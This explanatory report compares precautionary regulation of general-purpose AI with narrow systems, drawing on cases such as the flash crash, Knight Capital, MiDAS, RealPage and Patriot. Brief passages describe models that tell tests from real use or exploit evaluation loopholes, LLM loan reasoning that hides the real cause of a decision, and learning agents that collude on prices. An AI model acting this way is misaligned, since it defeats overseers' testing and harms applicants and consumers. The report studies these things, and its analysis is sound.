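# Precautionary governance of general-purpose AI compared with narrow task-specific systems

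## What makes an AI system narrow or general-purpose, and what is precaution?

Governments can regulate how people use artificial intelligence (AI), for example by setting rules for its use in lending or hiring and by holding someone liable when a system causes harm. They can also restrict a system before anyone has used it, and sometimes before anyone has built it. Such restrictions are precautionary measures, which governments impose to prevent possible harm before it has occurred or anyone has shown it to be likely. For narrow systems, each of which does one defined task such as pricing goods or scoring credit, legislators have mostly relied on rules of use and on correction after harm. Proposals for precautionary measures mostly concern general-purpose AI, which includes the models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Whether this difference in treatment makes sense depends partly on how engineers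 build and test the two kinds of system, and partly on what precautionary measures require of people who want to make something new.

### One task, or none in particular

A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will fail to repay can start with its old loans. For each loan, it has facts from the application (income, existing debts, size of the loan) and a label added later, either "repaid" or "defaulted". A training program then repeatedly adjusts a formula until the formula's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers call this supervised learning. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the method behind almost every task-specific system, the paper's term for a narrow system.

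The bank also keeps some old loans out of the training. Once the formula is ready, the bank runs it on these loans and compares its predictions with the known outcomes. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) reports results for two such formulas. Logistic regression adds up a borrower's facts with a weight on each and turns the total into a probability, while XGBoost combines many small decision trees. On the KS statistic, which measures how well a score separates defaulters from people who repaid, from 0 (no separation) to 100 (perfect separation), the regression got about 29 and XGBoost about 40. Neither result is outstanding, but a bank can use them to choose between the formulas and judge roughly how far to trust its choice.

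Developers start building a general-purpose model without choosing a specific task for it. For a language model, they take a large body of text, hide words in it, and train the model to fill the gaps. The hidden words serve as the answers, so nobody has to label the data, which is why the method is called self-supervision. To do well on arbitrary sentences, the model has to build an internal representation of how words relate, and that representation turns out to be useful for many tasks that nobody trained it to do.

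This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 governments and international bodies helped to review. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After pre-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, and combine it with other parts, such as a chat window, filters and web access, to make a system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that contains the model GPT-5.

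After that, other companies adapt the model. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can fine-tune a model (train it further on its own examples) without knowing how the maker built it, and the maker doesn't need to know what the company wants it for. By contrast, a bank that wanted its credit formula to predict insurance claims would normally discard the formula and build a new one.

### How general is general?

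Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI fairly broadly, as any AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Their examples include image generators, robot-control models and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. They count AlphaFold 3 because researchers can adapt it to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, though others could reasonably call it narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think a two-way split is too crude and suggest five levels of generality. The fourth level covers most domains of human cognitive work, and the fifth covers all of them. Lawmakers need a yes-or-no test, so they have had to draw a line somewhere along that scale.

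Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much higher bar, though people disagree about how high. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the term for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar higher, at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. By that standard, AI in October 2025 was narrower than an educated person overall, though far ahead on some specific tasks.

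Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in virtually any field, and in a fraction of the time. AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, but it isn't a superintelligence because it can't do anything else.

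The distinction matters for regulation because some arguments for precaution concern models that companies already sell, while others concern AGI or superintelligence. A general-purpose model can be useful or dangerous even if it is far less capable than either.

### What a test can establish

Wang and colleagues explain why testing on held-back examples works so well for narrow systems. The test is targeted, because a credit formula has one job and everybody knows what to measure. It is well-scoped, because the formula accepts only certain inputs and the bank will use it only on loans, so a decent sample of loans can cover most of the cases it will handle. It is also reproducible, because a regulator with the same formula and the same loans will get the same score. The test can therefore show whether the formula does its job, but that doesn't make a narrow system safe. Old loans can't show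 how the formula will do in a recession unlike any in the records, for instance, and Wang and colleagues grant that technical and institutional difficulties remain.

Now suppose the bank uses a language model instead. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models on real mortgage applications, sets the models up for this task with a prompt, without training them further. The prompt tells the model to act as a mortgage underwriting assistant and gives it the application: income, loan amount, the ratio of debt to income, the ratio of the loan to the property's value, and a few more items, including the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood. The model must answer in two lines, one for the decision and one for the reasons for any denial, which it picks from nine standard codes.

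The bank can still test the result on old cases. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) reports a similar test on a public dataset of credit-card customers. It compares methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid; 0.5 is a coin toss. A random forest, another narrow method that pools many decision trees, scored 0.78, and a language model scored 0.72. The language model also reached 0.78 when a narrow classifier's prediction was added to its prompt. Trimming the prompt to the eight most informative facts helped the language model catch about seven more defaulters in every hundred. This is one small study on one dataset, so it is weak evidence about which method predicts better. But it does show that a language model's score depends on its prompt, so the bank has to test again if it rewrites the prompt.

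Scope is harder still. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, using paired versions with identical finances and one other detail changed. A more formal tone raised approvals by 3.3 percentage points in one model and 4.4 in another. Signs of good English raised them by two to five points in three models. In a further model, a single sentence about religion shifted approvals by 3.7 points in favour of minority faiths. When that sentence changed the decision, the model's written reasoning cited religion only about one time in eight. The effects are small, and the researchers warn that some of the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended detail.

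A logistic regression can also discriminate, for example through a postcode, but it has no input for tone of voice, so nobody needs to test for bias based on it. For a language model, the list of things to test for is open-ended. Arcuschin and colleagues used another language model to suggest what to test for, and they acknowledge that their method misses anything that model fails to suggest.

All this concerns only lending. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and debug software, and a good score on loans is no evidence of how well it does any of them. Developers therefore test for broad abilities such as reasoning, usually with large sets of short questions. Wang and colleagues think the link between those scores and performance on real tasks is often quite tenuous. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" because results before release often seem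 to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Bank supervisors have not solved the problem either. When the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, issued new guidance on managing model risk in April 2026, it excluded generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

Developers also test general-purpose models for particular dangers, so the contrast with narrow systems is not absolute. Bengio and colleagues describe how several companies tested new models in 2025 for their potential to help novices develop biological weapons, could not rule out meaningful help, and released the models with additional safeguards. Those tests had a clear enough target but did not show that the models were safe. The precautionary principle addresses what should happen in that situation.

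### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle developed in environmental policy. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This commitment is fairly modest. It rules out one reason for delay but doesn't tell governments what to do, and it covers only grave threats and cost-effective measures.

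Six years later, 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records their statement, which drops both of Rio's limits. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and doesn't require measures to be cost-effective. The participants added that the proponent of an activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". They complained that under existing law, damage was mostly cleaned up afterwards and victims had to prove what had caused it.

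The Rio Declaration is the usual example of the weak form of the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The strong form, usually illustrated by the Wingspread Statement, requires whoever wants to go ahead to show first that it is safe. The two forms lead to different decisions when the evidence is inconclusive, such as when a company's tests of a new AI model neither reveal a serious danger nor rule one out. Under the weak form, a regulator could order safeguards or more tests without waiting for proof of danger, but it would have to justify each measure. Under the strong form, the company could not release the model until it had shown that the model was safe.

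How heavy that burden is depends on what the company has built. The maker of a credit scorer can at least attempt the proof, since the scorer has one use and a test that fits it. For a general model nobody knows how to demonstrate safety across every use that somebody might find for it, so the strong form, read literally, could come close to a ban. (Critics have long called the principle vague or self-defeating, a dispute of its own.)

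The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) was an attempt to turn the idea into something officials could administer. They must begin by identifying a possible harmful effect and obtaining as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. The principle comes into play only if that evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. Whether to act is then a political decision, and doing nothing is a permissible answer. If officials do act, their measures should be:

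- proportional to the level of protection they have chosen
- non-discriminatory, so that comparable cases get the same treatment
- consistent with earlier measures in similar areas
- based on a look at the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting
- subject to review as the science develops
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence

The European Commission explains proportionality to mean that a measure must not aim at zero risk, which rarely exists, and that officials should consider milder options that would protect people equally well, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. A total ban may be disproportionate, but in some cases it may be "the sole possible response". Officials should also weigh harm that surfaces only after ten or twenty years. Review means that a measure lasts for as long as the science stays inconclusive and the risk seems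 too high to impose on society. Its duration depends more on research than on a set date, so somebody has to do that research.

European law already required approval before sale for drugs, pesticides and food additives, and presumed a hazard until the company had shown otherwise. The European Commission declined to make this reversal of the burden of proof a general rule, and wanted to decide case by case for everything else. Europe therefore had something like the strong form of precaution for certain products and the weak form for the rest. The European Court of Justice had reasoned in the weaker way in 1998, in a case about the ban on exports of British beef during the BSE ("mad cow") crisis. It said that where the risk to health is uncertain, institutions may act before its seriousness becomes "fully apparent". All of this concerned health and the environment, so applying it to AI means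 arguing by analogy.

### Where a rule can bite

A rule on AI can take effect before training, before release, while people are using the system, or after it has done harm.

A government could require permission for a training run or limit its size, but because there is no model to test before training, the developer would have to justify the run with plans and experience with earlier models. Bengio and colleagues note that policies on access to data or computing power strongly affect the pre-training of general models, which requires large amounts of both. This is also why some lawmakers use the amount of computation as a trigger for regulation. A bank can train a simple credit formula on an ordinary computer, so a computation threshold would rarely apply to such systems.

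Evaluators can examine a system before its release, the stage at which new drugs are approved. According to Bengio and colleagues, reliable testing of general models at this stage has become harder because more models now distinguish a test from real use or exploit loopholes in the evaluation, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Companies can also use a model internally before they offer it to anyone else, and a rule that applies only at release would miss anything that goes wrong during that time.

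Rules on use bind the lender whatever tool it chooses, and can require it to explain a refusal or forbid it to discriminate. With a narrow system, such rules also affect the design, because the developer knows the purpose and often works closely with the customer. With a general-purpose model, one company may build it, a second adapt it and a third offer it to the public, possibly in different countries. Wang and colleagues expect it to be slow and expensive for courts to work out who was responsible for what.

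Damages, fines and repairs come after harm has occurred. Liability usually extends only to harm that a defendant could have foreseen, and the maker of a general model can't foresee many of its uses. Wang and colleagues compare such makers to those of telephones, whom nobody holds liable for crimes that people organise by phone. Remedies after the event also depend on whether the harm can be corrected. A bank can compensate a borrower it wrongly turned down, but even Wang and colleagues, who generally prefer rules on use, accept that a later remedy may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible damage.

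## How have narrow systems caused economic harm?

Past failures of narrow systems also show how well it works to correct systems after they cause harm. The best-documented economic cases involve trading programs that traded too fast for people to step in, pricing software that may have weakened competition, a state agency that repeated one mistake thousands of times, and a company that relied too heavily on a forecast.

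The selling program in the 2010 flash crash, the software behind Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud followed fixed rules that programmers had written and learned nothing from data, so critics reasonably object when people cite them as failures of AI. They are still useful evidence about software that makes decisions quickly or in bulk, as learning systems also do. Pricing algorithms and Zillow's house-price models are better evidence about systems that find their own strategies or make their own predictions.

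### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account at length and adds an analysis of trading in the market where the fall began.

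The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

This rule is flawed because high volume doesn't necessarily mean many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts, along with other intermediaries. These firms don't hold much for long, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Their resales still counted as volume, so the program could sell faster even if few new buyers had arrived.

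Other traders spread the selling pressure to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares. Standing offers to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

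Prices of individual shares became erratic just as the E-mini was recovering. Many trading firms withdrew because they had hit their internal risk limits or suspected that the prices they were receiving were wrong. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. The main indices closed about 3% below the previous day's level.

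Berman rejected both some people's view that high-frequency traders were to blame for the whole episode and the view that these firms steady the market. Seventeen of them accounted for 40–50% of the dollar volume in shares that day, and they seem to have taken as much liquidity from the market as they provided. Kirilenko and colleagues found that such traders' behaviour in the E-mini market didn't change when prices fell. Most of the programs probably did what their owners had set them to do, so testing any one of them alone could easily have missed the problem.

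The exchanges then cancelled every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more away from the last price before 2:40. The SEC counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. This helped people who had traded at the most absurd prices, but the cut-off was harsh on others. Procter & Gamble shares fell as much as 36% that day, so none of the trades in the minute of the lowest price, when almost 500,000 shares changed hands, qualified for cancellation.

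Within months the SEC also approved a trial of automatic halts for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% or more in five minutes, trading in it would pause. The exchanges later extended the trial to more shares and some funds, and about a dozen pauses occurred in the first few months. Berman thought the trial had gone well but warned that such measures, including the price bands planned to follow it, treated the symptom and not necessarily the cause. On 24 August 2015, the bands set off nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that became harder to price as a result.

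### Knight Capital

Regulators also wanted brokers to catch bad orders before they reached an exchange. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a precautionary rule for narrow systems, which requires brokers with direct market access to have controls against erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit. Most of the rule was in force by July 2011. About a year later Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in an accident that the rule was meant to prevent.

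The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes Knight's router, a program that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. It didn't test Power Peg again.
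3. In late July 2012 it installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

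Knight's router produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, the technology team tried to fix the router while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

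Losses from a trading error nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, which merged with another trading firm in July 2013. Knight also paid a $12 million SEC fine over the error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The SEC's rule required roughly the right safeguards. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. In its compliance review, Knight concluded that it met the rule, but it didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. The case is therefore only weak evidence against precaution itself, but it does provide good evidence that someone needs to check whether companies follow precautionary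 rules.

### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Two rival shops normally break competition law if they agree to keep their prices high. But the law in most countries doesn't forbid tacit collusion, in which the shops never communicate and each keeps its prices high because it has learned that undercutting the other starts a price war. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether fairly simple learning programs would arrive at tacit collusion by themselves.

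Their main simulation had two firms, each with one product and an algorithm to set its price. In every period, each algorithm chose one of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It could see what both firms had charged in the previous period, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation and each price it might choose, it kept an estimate of long-run profit, 3,375 estimates in all. After each period it updated one of them, using a method called Q-learning:

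new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ (0.95 in the main simulation) controls how much future profit matters. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They had no instructions to cooperate and no prior information about the market.

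To measure the result, the researchers calculated what share of the possible gain from collusion the firms obtained:

Δ = (profit earned − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0% means full competition, and a Δ of 100% means that the firms earn as much as a monopoly would. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%. In the settings studied most closely, adding competitors helped customers, but Δ was still large, falling from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

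To test whether the high profits came from collusion or from a failure to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and watched the other. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival cut its own price by about 13% in the next period. Both prices then gradually rose again, in most cases over five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the total profit of the algorithm that made it by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory, so that they couldn't punish a price cut, profits fell close to the competitive level. These results are strong evidence that the algorithms had learned a collusive strategy.

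The study by Calvano and colleagues is weaker evidence about real shops. The algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle with mid-range settings. That is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its price once a day, and about 19 months for one that changes it every minute. Prices started to rise much earlier, but the researchers acknowledge that the time scale remains an open issue.

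Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise the study in a shorter article of the same name. Since stations don't announce their use of the software, the team searched for sudden changes in their pricing, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if it changed in at least two of four such ways within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

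Because stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as better management, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, on the theory that headquarters often helps to pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In areas with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with areas where none did. A margin is the gap between price and cost, so pump prices rose by much less than 40%. Adoption had a much weaker effect on stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software affected competition and didn't just help stations predict demand.

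The researchers inferred which stations used the software, and they couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product or how it worked. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. Still, after adopting the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, which looks a lot like the punishment in the simulations.

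Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish price cuts. Regulators could plausibly do this because the software only sets prices.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that learning algorithms in simulated securities markets could earn collusive profits without communicating. The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. No known crash fits that description.

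### RealPage

The biggest US legal dispute over pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to landlords using models that learn from data to predict supply and demand. According to ProPublica, prosecutors mainly alleged that landlords shared confidential information through the software, which let them compete less and charge more. Such sharing is easier to challenge in court than the behavior Calvano and colleagues simulated. The algorithms don't have to discover how to punish a rival if one company collects data from many landlords and advises them all.

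The US Department of Justice (2025) filed a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. It would bar RealPage, with limited exceptions, from using confidential data from competing properties when it recommends a rent. RealPage could still train its models on such data, but only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. The settlement includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*.

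Renters sued separately, and a federal court approved their settlements with RealPage and landlords, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The fund totals $359,925,000, according to the official claims website, the Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who rented homes in properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether they broke the law. Some states and cities made their own deals. One landlord agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

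It is too early to know whether the new limits will lower rents. They stop landlords from pooling recent confidential data through RealPage, but they wouldn't prevent the kind of collusion in the simulations, where the algorithms needed only each other's prices.

### False accusations of fraud in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what their employers had reported. It often spread a person's earnings evenly across three months, so someone who worked for a few weeks and then lost the job could appear to have earned money while claiming benefits.

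When the records didn't match, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. If the person didn't answer within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

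Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud cases that its automated system, MiDAS, had decided alone and found that 20,965 of them, 93%, were not fraud. Including cases in which staff played some part, the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people. One careless official could have made the same mistake, but not so many times in under two years. Checking even 50 decisions against the original files would almost certainly have exposed such a high error rate. MiDAS performed a single task and its decisions were easy to test, but the agency didn't test them adequately.

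Michigan ended the fully automatic decisions in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. Victims who wanted damages beyond their refunds had to spend years in court. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, but some of the people it had accused had gone bankrupt by the time a court gave final approval in January 2024.

### Zillow's bet on its forecasts

Zillow, a US property website, had long published automated estimates of house values, using models trained on past sales and other property data. In 2018 it began buying houses, planning to make minor repairs and resell them within a few months. By 2021 it was using its estimate as the opening cash offer for some homes.

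Using the models to buy houses was much more demanding than using them to show estimates on a website. A website visitor can treat an estimate as a rough guide, so a 5% overestimate does little harm. A company that buys thousands of houses on thin margins can lose money on most of them with the same error, and it also has to predict how prices will change before it can resell. In 2021 Zillow bought heavily during a boom, and then price growth slowed.

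In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for one quarter and planned to cut about 25% of its staff. The home-buying business lost about $881 million that year. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected. It is hard to say how much of the loss was due to the forecasting models, since Zillow also chose to expand quickly and had trouble finding enough workers to repair the houses.

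No regulator had to step in. Shareholders and employees bore most of the losses, while some homeowners probably sold their homes for more than they could have got elsewhere.

### What limited the damage

Each of these systems could do only one kind of work. Knight's router could only send orders, and MiDAS could only process claims in Michigan. The effects sometimes spread anyway, as when the flash crash moved from futures to shares within minutes through traders who dealt in both. But each failure had a fairly small set of plausible victims.

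In most cases it was also clear who was responsible, including whom to fine after Knight's accident and whom to sue over MiDAS. Responsibility for the flash crash was harder to establish, since SEC staff needed three months just to collect and analyse the stock-market data. The case of the German petrol stations is harder still. If the estimates are right, many drivers paid too much, but nobody can say with confidence which stations used the software, and the drivers have no obvious legal claim even if those stations are identified.

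People could switch off all of these systems, but some took much longer to stop than others. The exchange's safeguard paused the E-mini automatically. Knight took 45 minutes to stop its system, partly because it had no clear procedure for disconnecting a faulty one. MiDAS made automatic findings of fraud for nearly two years, and the renters' settlement covers seven years of leases. The slow cases were those where each decision looked ordinary on its own, so people saw a pattern only after many complaints or a statistical study.

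Most of the losses were financial. Courts and companies can return money, but they returned only part of it, and often late. A renter who overpaid in 2018 had to wait until 2026 for a court to approve the settlement, and a refund from Michigan could not undo a bankruptcy.

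## How have narrow systems caused harm in war?

Deaths in an air strike can't be undone, whereas courts could repay at least part of what people lost to Michigan's fraud software or to high rents. The best-documented deaths involve Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The evidence on newer systems in Gaza, Ukraine and Libya is much weaker because it comes mostly from journalists, anonymous officers and armies with an interest in the findings.

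Like Knight Capital's router, the Patriot missile system followed fixed criteria and did not learn from data. It is still good evidence of what happens when people have to supervise a machine that picks out targets in seconds.

### The Patriot shootings

Patriot's software classifies objects on its radar by how they fly and whether they answer an automatic radio challenge called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

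Late on 22 March 2003, as a British Tornado jet descended towards an air base in Kuwait, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Army had based the classification criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough for a descending jet to meet. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

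The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment without warning the airmen. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

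US Central Command blamed the failed IFF equipment and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules among eight factors that contributed to the accident. The others included the classification criteria and the training, which taught crews to fire early and trust the system.

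On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's explanation that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two launches. Central Command's summary didn't explain why the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

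*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the Army's later study of the shootings. After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nobody could fire without a second check. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. The missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

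In both accounts there was no Iraqi missile, but they conflict over whether the command centre meant to fire. Hawley's version explains more, but he published it 14 years later and was not a neutral observer, since he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and succeeded against at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot's two mistaken shootings amounted to an error rate of about 0.005% per sortie, which would look excellent in a test, but they made up 18% of its eleven engagements.

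Such a rare error is hard to find in advance. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 95% chance of showing no mistaken shooting. But the Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF system had already performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot didn't fire again during the campaign. The restriction worked partly because Iraq had no more ballistic missiles in the air. Hawley writes that batteries would often have had too little time to ask during a real attack.

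### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it enough, or to miss what it fails to report. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the general in charge of Army air defence saw this bias in the Patriot crews and complained of "unwarranted trust in automation". He described their work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

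Psychologists have found the same tendency in experiments. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events but occasionally missed one. Those students noticed 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same events.

Training might reduce overreliance on AI. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice that supposedly came from a human or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, and those with more experience did so less. This was an online task with nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence about soldiers under fire. Hawley is less hopeful because he thinks people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and stepping in at the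 right moment. He also thinks that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

Giving people more control also has risks. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. *Machine Failing* (2024) groups this case with the Patriot shootings and a 2017 collision that killed ten American sailors, and traces all of them partly to how the military buys and develops software. If that is right, putting a person in charge does little to prevent mistakes when the display is confusing.

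### Target recommendations in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had learned which features were typical of known militants, such as frequent changes of phone, and then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. It marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike, and a third alerted officers when a suspect came home.

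According to the officers, the army approved Lavender's use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the people on it weren't militants, though the army didn't necessarily attack all of them.

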